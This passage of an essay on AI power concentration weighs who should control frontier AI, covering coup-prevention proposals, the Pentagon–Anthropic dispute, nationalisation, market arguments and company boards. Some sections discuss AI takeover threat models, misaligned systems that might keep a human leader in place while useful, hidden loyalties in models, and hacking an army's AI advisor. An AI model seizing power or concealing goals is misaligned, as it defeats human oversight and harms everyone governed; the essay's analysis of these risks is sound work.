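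A reply in the discussion of Forethought's report argues that people have a much stronger incentive to race if the winner can dominate everyone else, so credible limits on the winner could slow the race. This seems more plausible for companies under one legal system than for the United States and China, since nobody could enforce such limits on both countries.

More holders could also mean more misuse and theft. If ten organisations each have a copy of a model's weights, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing it each year, the chance that at least one copy leaks in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. But dividing control doesn't require more copies. Suppose there is only one copy, and three parties must consent before anyone can use it without safeguards. If a plotter has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each party, the chance of corrupting all three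 is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The real risk would be higher if the three shared an employer or a political loyalty. Any one of them could also block a legitimate use. The risk of misuse and theft is therefore a strong objection to handing out weights, but a much weaker one to requiring consent. Forethought proposes letting trusted outsiders use dangerous capabilities while several parties monitor them, which does not require giving anyone the weights.

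Claude Mythos has made this trade-off more urgent. In 2025, Forethought recommended giving strong cyber capabilities first to people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Project Glasswing similarly gave defenders early access to Mythos, but Anthropic chose the first partners itself.

Mythos-level hacking also makes one of Forethought's scenarios seem closer. In it, a few officers with clearance for the best cyber tools hack the AI system that advises the rest of the army, and use it to tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. The plot requires an army that relies heavily on one advice system, and a flaw in that system that the officers' tools can find and exploit, but it doesn't require robot soldiers. If AI does most of the hacking, fewer people have to join the plot, so fewer have a chance to refuse. Giving more defenders access to the tools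 would help close such flaws, but it would also increase the number of people who could misuse them, so whether wider access is safer depends largely on how quickly the defenders can patch.

A determined leader could still dismantle many of the checks. Forethought admits this, but replies that a coalition might defend them, and that governments cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for AI they buy. However, its follow-up notes that government contracts often require the company to retain no data, and a company that cannot see how a government uses its model will struggle to enforce any terms. The follow-up also cites South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024 and probably prevented something worse. Automation could eliminate such refusals by replacing the people who make them.

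### Human takeover and AI takeover

Some people who worry mainly about AI systems seizing power for themselves have a different objection. The announcement of Forethought's report suggested that work on preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A commenter replied that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen if it ended the race that causes most of the risk from AI.

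Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of it. If the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is 30 per cent, preventing the coup replaces a loss of 10 per cent with an expected loss of 30 per cent. Given those losses, the commenter's argument works whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10 per cent.

A reply disputed the assumption that coups are equally likely to succeed whether or not AI is aligned. Someone staging an AI-enabled coup has to trust the systems to seize power and then hand it over. If the systems do so, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. If the chance of an AI takeover in those cases is only 5 per cent, preventing the coup replaces a loss of 10 per cent with an expected loss of 5 per cent, and is worthwhile after all. Another participant doubted that a successful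 coup is such strong evidence of alignment, since misaligned systems might keep a human leader in place while this was useful to them.

The figure of a tenth is also disputed. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would, though it acknowledges that training them for economic work could make them less nice.

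Many of the measures guard against both human takeover and misaligned AI. Audits for hidden loyalties can also find goals that nobody intended, and security against tampering makes it harder for either plotters or misaligned systems to corrupt the next generation of models. The two goals conflict most over whether to merge frontier development into a single project. A participant who defended Forethought's position guessed that merging would make a human takeover more likely and a takeover by misaligned AI less likely. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the greater danger could therefore accept every audit and security measure in the plan and still want a single project.

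## The case for giving elected governments the final say

Anyone who wants a single frontier project, or one final authority over several companies, has to say who should have that authority. A common answer is an elected government. Those who give it include US defence officials who want to use AI in war, security researchers worried about Chinese spies, and left-wing writers who want to take the companies away from their owners.

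### The Pentagon's argument

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's contract limited what the military could do with its model, Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to remove such limits in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. He directed the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppliers would then no longer be able to restrict military uses that the law allowed.

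Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes the democratic case for this rule in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Congress passes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so he argues that a company that adds its own rules is making public policy without being elected. He still wants guardrails "tuned for military applications", and thinks existing surveillance law and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are enough.

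Michael also compares Anthropic to other suppliers, saying that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the military where it can fly their planes (podcast interview transcribed by CDR Salamander, 2026, in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). The comparison is imperfect, because an aircraft maker cannot usually stop a plane it has delivered, while an AI company may keep running and updating its model. But this difference makes Michael's practical worry more serious. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael took the question as a sign that the model might refuse to work during the next operation and leave troops at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. Claude was then the only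 AI model the military could use in classified settings.

Michael's best example is a drone swarm approaching a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep. AI could pick out the decoys and aim a laser at the real drones faster than people could. In another example, the military has two minutes to stop a hypersonic missile. Michael says Anthropic's answer was that the military should call the company, though he acknowledges that Anthropic denies this. The military should not have to call a supplier at that moment. However, Axios reported in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon, except on mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. Michael's examples count against a strict version of the weapons limit, but they don't support dropping the surveillance limit.

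Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no company could dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions or object to individual uses. He later accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over those decisions and designated it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that threatens government systems. A federal judge permanently blocked the designation in August. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, accept that a supplier able to restrict uses during a military operation is a real reliability problem. But they point out that a customer who dislikes the terms can decline to renew the contract and switch to a competitor.

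That was hard to do quickly while the Pentagon depended on one model. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The risk of a sudden refusal is therefore much smaller than it was in January, and the Pentagon's case now rests mostly on the argument from democracy.

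Michael made a broader claim in October, when he was asked in a video interview with The Information whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were, and that the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The interview took place the day after the first full meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Michael had become a vice chair, responsible for the government's relationship with the companies and for how they report incidents. He said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government learned that someone had jailbroken it, meaning bypassed its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic describes the bypass as narrow.

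In February, Michael objected to a supplier's limits on the military's use of a product. By October he was defending the government's power to decide what a company may do with its model for everybody else. The comparison with Boeing does not justify this broader power, because a buyer's freedom to use what it has bought gives it no authority over the seller's other customers. That power has to come from the government's role as a regulator.

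### The security argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that no start-up could safely handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because rival states would try to steal it and only a government could organise the necessary defences. Aschenbrenner predicted some form of US government project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with AI companies acting much like defence contractors. War on the Rocks (2025) later argued for stronger protection, citing a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

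Recent evidence supports the claim that the companies are vulnerable. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Level 3 keeps out criminals but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says that protection against the most capable states requires level 5, which could take five years of research and development. In July, the cybersecurity start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts, according to Harjas (2026) in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*.

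Companies also have too little reason to fix the problem themselves, because they would bear only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security costs a company $10 billion and cuts the chance of a theft from 20 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $30 billion, the improvement is worth 0.15 × $30 billion, or $4.5 billion, to the company, so it will not buy it. If that theft would cost the whole country $500 billion, the improvement is worth $75 billion to the country. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) therefore want Washington to treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

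This is a good argument for the state to pay for security, require it or help provide it, but a weaker one for letting the state decide how anyone uses the models. A government can guard a bank's vault without choosing who gets a loan. A 2024 Hoover Institution design for a public-private partnership put security standards and the defence of data centres under their own headings, alongside electric power, money and company duties. Harjas instead concludes from the same weaknesses that America should not let the companies advance the frontier until they are secure.

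It is also unclear how much better the government would do. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Supporters of a larger state role can fairly say that this shows the need for investment, but it also means that transferring the weights to the government would not by itself make them safe.

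### The argument for public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take over the AI companies without paying their owners. The piece republishes and expands on an October column for the news outlet Zeteo, which readers had mistaken for a proposal to bail the companies out. One reader pointed out that France had paid industry huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

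Ackerman calls this a "sovereignty question" about whether the public or a handful of rich people should rule. Those few people control a technology that may eliminate many white-collar jobs and that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. Outsiders cannot see into the companies, so they cannot tell whether such forecasts are honest or a way to attract investors. The companies also help write their own rules. Ackerman attacks a draft bill promoted by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal, so Ackerman is unfair to read the bill as permission to harm up to 50 people. The stronger complaint is that a company is proposing when the state may stop it.

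Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the means of confiscation. This 1950 law lets the president prioritise defence orders, direct supplies and demand information, but whether it could transfer ownership is doubtful at best. Ackerman also fears that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, yet the officials who run that state would probably take charge of a confiscated company. Public ownership would remove the private owners but leave open who in government would control the company.

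Few people with political power seem to support nationalisation. Ackerman concedes that none of the books behind the column proposed it, and legislators who openly favour it are hard to find. Other critics of the companies want public authority over them without public ownership. Aaron Regunberg, quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, sees a moratorium on data centres as leverage for "real democratic control". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define levels of hazard and that independent examiners work inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to act urgently and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. Michael is suspicious when companies ask for regulation, because he thinks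 they want the government to hold back their rivals too.

### Where the arguments meet

| | Pentagon | Security | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | A supplier refuses during an operation | A hostile state steals the weights | A few owners rule everyone else |
| What the state would control | Military use, and lately access for others | Protection of weights and research | The companies themselves |
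| Would the companies stay private? | Yes | Usually | No |
| What might satisfy its supporters | Several suppliers that set no limits of their own | Defences that keep out foreign states | Transfer of ownership |

All three arguments rely on the government having legal authority over everyone in the country and the power to enforce it. The government does have that power. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June directive kept Anthropic's two models offline for 18 days. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought in March that the pressure on Anthropic already resembled the start of a "partial nationalization" of the industry. But the ability to coerce a company cannot justify coercing it, since a military junta would have the same ability.

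Elections are supposed to justify giving governments the final say. The Pentagon and Ackerman rely on them most, because both object to decisions by unelected people. The security argument barely depends on elections, because an unelected government could protect model weights just as well. Someone who accepts only that argument has no particular reason to prefer democratic control.

### Does an election authorise every lawful use?

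The Pentagon's reasoning is roughly that voters elect the president and Congress, who make the law, so voters have authorised a use of AI if the law does not forbid it. The last step is weak, because there are different reasons a law might not forbid something. Sometimes legislators have considered a practice and chosen not to restrict it. For example, the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes, and lawmakers chose that exclusion.

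At other times, legislatures have passed no law on a practice because it was impossible or far too expensive. If following one person around the clock takes ten officers, a force of 100,000 can follow at most 10,000 people, so a legislature has little reason to forbid following everybody. Once AI can do most of the work, that limit disappears without any legislature having voted to remove it. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer who resigned from OpenAI in March, made a similar complaint. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

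American courts are sometimes reluctant to read large new powers into old laws. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Supreme Court decision from February 2026, which held that an emergency statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. The case is only partly comparable to "any lawful use", because it was about whether a statute granted a power, while "any lawful use" depends largely on whether anything forbids a use. Still, the decision is a reason not to treat an old law as consent to whatever later becomes possible.

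The executive also strongly influences what counts as lawful. The Pentagon can change its own regulations on autonomy, which Michael cites as a safeguard. Hegseth's memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, including those for testing and certification. Endrias and Rozenshtein raise the same concern about OpenAI's Pentagon contract, whose published limits may be tied to laws and policies that the government can change at any time.

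Michael and President Trump describe different authorities. Michael's account begins with Congress, whereas Trump wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Commanders have to make battlefield decisions, but a legislature has a much better claim to decide whether the state may use AI to watch its own citizens, because that is a question of general policy.

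Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that somebody must decide while the law is out of date, and that a chief executive's opinion of what Congress should have said has no democratic standing. If voters dislike the result, they can elect a Congress that will change the law. This is a strong case against letting companies write general rules for the military, but it does not show that Congress consents to every use it has not addressed. It would be more democratic for Congress to decide on major new uses before they begin. The January memorandum leaves little time for that, because it calls for the latest models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release.

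Voters also cannot judge or punish decisions that they never hear about, though some secrecy is unavoidable in defence. The administration has created what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. Participating companies could see the framework behind it, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if companies were building potentially harmful capabilities and governments were using them, "we wouldn't know". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access moving quietly out of open politics and into national security.

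### Police and military power

The most serious objection to state control is that a government already has police, prisons and an army. A company that wants to dominate a country has to get past these institutions or corrupt them, while a head of state commands many of them. With frontier AI, that leader might no longer need people who could refuse orders. PBS reports Amodei's concern that AI-assisted mass surveillance could track dissent. A government that used it this way could weaken the opposition parties and protests that make the next election a real contest, which winning an earlier election gives it no right to do.

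Supporters of government control reply that citizens can vote out a governing party but not the chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI, however much the company's decisions affect them. A chief executive with good intentions may also have a worse successor. This is a strong objection to giving companies the final say, and Amodei's good reasons for a particular limit do not answer it.

But the reply compares only two possible holders, and it is stronger for some parts of government than for others. A legislature that debates a rule in public, and courts that can enforce it against the president, have a much stronger democratic claim than an official who can restrict a model within two hours. One can also reject a company's veto and still insist on limits for the state. A commentator for Fox News, for example, opposes any corporate veto over national defence but says that some decisions should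 never go entirely to autonomous systems.

Even a well-run election leaves out most of the people affected. Anthropic's customers outside the United States had no vote on the government that issued the June directive.

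## The case for private developers who can refuse the state

A government that automates its police and army needs fewer people to cooperate, but it may still need the companies that supply the AI. Anthropic and a group of free-market analysts both want those companies to stay independent enough to refuse its demands. But Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, while the free-market analysts fear that officials would abuse that power.

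### Anthropic's two refusals

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He says the company's contracts had never included either use.

Amodei argues that surveillance law has fallen behind. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the example of a government that records every conversation held in public. Such recording would probably be constitutional, and AI would make it practical. Amodei wants legislation to close such gaps, so the refusal is partly a stopgap until Congress decides.

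The objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Amodei accepts that they may prove critical to national defence, but thinks current models would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. A more reliable model would remove this objection, but not Amodei's other fear that a handful of people could run a drone army alone. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) therefore suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch for such weapons and banning their use inside the country.

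Anthropic claims the right to decline military work, not a veto over military policy. Amodei concedes that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and he promised to help with the move if it did. Similarly, a doctor can refuse to take part in executions without abolishing the death penalty. The case for refusal is strongest where the company knows something its customer may not, such as how often its model makes mistakes. It is weaker where the company is judging what the law ought to be, although even then the company is only declining to do the work itself.

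The courts have not settled how far the government may punish a refusal. The August ruling for Anthropic covered one supply-chain risk designation. The company was also fighting a second under a different statute (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In September an appeals court upheld the second designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

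### What other developers accepted

The day after Amodei's statement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Google later signed one too. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify the press report describing Google's terms.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's reported contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Wide national security use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
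| Mass surveillance of Americans | No | No deliberate surveillance, even with data the government has bought | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight |
| Means of enforcement | Contract terms, and safeguards built into Claude | OpenAI's own filters and staff, and a right to terminate | No right to veto lawful operations, and Google must help adjust its filters on request |

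OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third on high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. But the weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so a change of policy might loosen it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. In the published wording, however, the only rule with a date is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the sentence that cites it is about testing.

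The surveillance terms are stronger. OpenAI added them on 2 March, after what The Intercept (2026) called widespread criticism of the original wording. They forbid deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, a practice that Amodei had complained about and that current law apparently allows. Because the terms cover only "deliberate" tracking, they still leave some room for information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

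OpenAI also runs the model on cloud servers, where its filters and security-cleared staff can check for violations. It argues that this rules out autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the device. That seems too confident. In the drone army that Amodei imagines, each drone has its own AI system, but a more powerful system coordinates them all and could run in a data centre.

Google kept less control, since its reported contract includes an expectation about surveillance and weapons but gives the company no way to enforce it. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that more than 560 employees had urged Google's chief executive to refuse such a deal. Google did withdraw from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Elon Musk's xAI has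 also given the Pentagon broad classified access.

With this many suppliers, one company's refusal does little to stop the government. If four companies offered equally good models and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four refused would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The Pentagon's AI chief told reporters that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority. A refusal can still cause delay and start a public argument, as Anthropic's did. But it would stop the government only if the other suppliers also refused or had nothing comparable to sell. If they had nothing comparable, the company that refused would have a worrying amount of power.

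### The market-liberal argument

Free-market analysts are much less worried about companies. Adam Thierer makes their case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He is responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed acquiring shares in them. Thierer argues that in a competitive market nobody needs an official's approval to try an idea, and a better product can displace a powerful company. He says that once officials choose which companies and designs to support, companies have more reason to please officials than customers. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

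On 2 June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called this a step in the right direction, but warned that the NSA director would have so much say over which models qualified that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies like Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The export-control directive that came ten days later used a different power and does not prove retaliation, but it makes his worry more plausible.

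Some market liberals also object to the state competing with private developers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* rejects a "public option", a government model that people could use instead of a private one. Someone concerned only with competition should welcome another competitor, so this objection must depend on distrust of the state itself.

Amodei wants much more regulation than Thierer does. Amodei's proposal would require outside experts to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse its release if it posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The threshold partly addresses that charge by exempting small developers, but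 a challenger would have to pay for testing just as it was catching up.

### Do the historical cases resemble frontier AI?

Thierer's first example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform it, concluded that the board protected existing airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. But the board was keeping out airlines that could otherwise have flown. The main barrier to new developers at the AI frontier is the cost of computing power, and abolishing a regulator would not lower it. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's view that this cost naturally concentrates economic power, though not necessarily in one or a few companies.

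The airline case is also weak evidence against Amodei's proposal, which is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA certifies that aircraft are safe, and it continued to do so after the board closed. Companies can gain too much influence over safety regulators as well, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed, but those crashes didn't persuade people that airlines should fly uncertified planes.

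Thierer blames licensing, price controls and protected monopolies for a long stagnation in telecommunications. Figures in American Heritage fit this account. Americans made about 200 million overseas calls in 1980 and 2.7 billion in 1992, eight years after full competition in long-distance service began. But that competition came after the government broke up AT&T, the dominant telephone company, through an antitrust suit. An earlier settlement, in 1956, had made AT&T license its patents widely, according to AEI, a think tank that also warns against excessive regulation of AI. Thierer accepts rules that apply to everyone, so these cases may not contradict the argument, but they show that governments sometimes have to use the law to create competition.

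Markets that have opened up can also come to be dominated by a few companies again. Brookings describes how the open internet helped start-ups grow before a handful of platforms came to dominate search, social media, mobile operating systems and digital advertising. Public control also does not always prevent invention. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) cites American public institutions behind advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power.

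Thierer's recent examples fit AI better because they involve officials pressuring particular companies. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes by late-night hosts. Officials with similar power over an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people.

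Carr needed no share in the broadcasters to do this, so the example also counts against Amodei's proposed power to block releases. Amodei would limit that power to four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also calls for protection against political favouritism. His criteria are much narrower than the "public interest" standard Carr invokes, but an official would still have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk.

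### How a small lead could grow

All of Thierer's cases assume that rivals have time to respond when one company pulls ahead. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they will. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. A gap of that size matters little while models improve gradually. But if AI takes over AI research, each generation of systems could build the next one faster, and the leader would get much further in the same few months.

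A simple formula shows the effect. If capability doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. With a three-month lead, the ratio is:

- about 1.2 if capability doubles every year
- 8 if it doubles every month
- 64 if it doubles every two weeks or so

The rival is still three months behind in every case. These numbers are illustrative, and the lead in months could also grow or shrink. Amodei also worries that a leader could use each generation of AI to train the next and become very hard to catch.

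Cotra describes two things such a company could do. It could sell its AI widely. Because people will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI, the police and the army would then rely on systems that might be loyal to the company's chief executive. Or it could use its AI only internally, to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

If Cotra is right, competition would no longer disperse power. Competition restrains a company because customers can leave and rivals can catch up. But customers can't restrain how a company uses a model it never sells, and rivals may not catch up before the leader has done something irreversible. Antitrust cases take years, so they may also come too late. Competition could even make the problem worse, because a company that fears a rival's runaway lead has a strong reason to seek one itself.

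Cotra says that all this depends heavily on how fast AI speeds up research. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. According to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026, but their public models were still close in capability in November. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the best closed ones, and a leading company cannot switch them off or stop others from improving them.

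None of this refutes Cotra's argument, which starts from a small lead and concerns what happens once AI does most of the research. Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased models. As Amodei told Fortune, open models still need computing power to train and run, so a company with far more of it could run many more copies.

It is hard to keep several companies evenly matched, and Cotra thinks a tighter race would leave less time to make AI safe. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would verify both. But "anyone" includes the Pentagon, so unless sellers could still restrict some uses, the sales requirement would end the right to refuse that Anthropic is defending. It might also have forced Anthropic in April to choose between selling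 Mythos Preview to the public, hacking abilities included, and not using the model itself.

### Who can refuse the company?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks AI companies as a danger behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Companies have the models, the computing power and the expertise, and some could try to manipulate their many millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least look suspicious. Still, Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is probably not enough. Companies could, for example, publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. In June, Amodei called for more separation of power inside AI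 companies, comparing the danger to the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state.

The regulation that Amodei proposes would only partly help. The government could block a model's release over the four listed risks, but executives using a model to gain power is not one of them. If they kept the model inside the company, there would be no release to block. Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also calls for independent evaluators and for security against threats from inside the company. Evaluators might notice misuse, but the security staff would work for the executives they were supposed to restrain.

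The Pentagon still had other suppliers after Anthropic refused. But if the head of a company far ahead of its rivals misused its best model, the public might have no comparable model to turn to.

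## Do boards, trusts and ownership rules restrain company leaders?

The company's directors are better placed than the public to stop such a chief executive, because they can dismiss the person in an afternoon without a court order or a rival model. Whether they would depends on who chose them for the board and whether staff and investors would accept the decision.

### How control of a company works

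In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the business. Shareholders can also remove or sue directors. Anthropic's 2023 announcement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only shareholders have these rights, which pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

Founders can sell most of a company and still control it if their shares carry extra votes. At Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders' shares have ten votes each and ordinary voting shares have one. A founder who holds one of every eleven voting shares has as many votes as the ordinary shareholders who hold the other ten, so slightly more than 9 per cent of the shares is enough for a majority.

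A company's charter, its basic legal document, sets out who has which votes. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, the board and the shareholders must normally both approve a change to the charter. The charter therefore restrains a company's leaders only if someone they don't control has to agree before it can be changed.

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, companies whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the public, sue over the balance, and they need 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so anyone with $2 million to spend could in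 principle qualify. Winning would be hard, because judges defer to any informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person might have made. Companies can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024. CNBC reported that change more than a year later.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) observes that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. The companies differ much more in who could hold them to that claim.

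| Company | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The board, whose members the Foundation can replace | The board and the Foundation, within terms agreed with two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four directors. Shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote | The board, where the trust's four seats are a majority | Mainly the board and the founders, with employees voting on some matters |
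| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding most votes | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | The board, with Page and Brin's votes |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most votes | In practice, nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | The board, with Zuckerberg's votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding most votes | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent | The board, with Musk's votes |

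At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive has enough votes to choose the directors who are supposed to supervise the chief executive. At Google, Page and Brin could have the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, dismissed, but nobody inside the company could overrule the two of them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI unit, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a body with a public mission that chooses most of the directors, so the useful evidence comes from those two.

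### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that by then employees had revolted, investors had applied huge pressure, and most of the directors who had removed Altman were on their way out.

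Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Microsoft had offered to hire them. It also had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the board could not threaten to withhold the models. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a deal in which they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of roughly $86 billion.

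This looks a lot like the coups that Davidson describes. The board announced who was in charge and gave almost no reasons, and each employee then had to guess what the others would do. Once several hundred had signed the letter threatening to leave, anyone loyal to the board faced staying at a company that might soon be empty. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter.

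The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. Lawyers who later reviewed the episode concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. The directors had also been badly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

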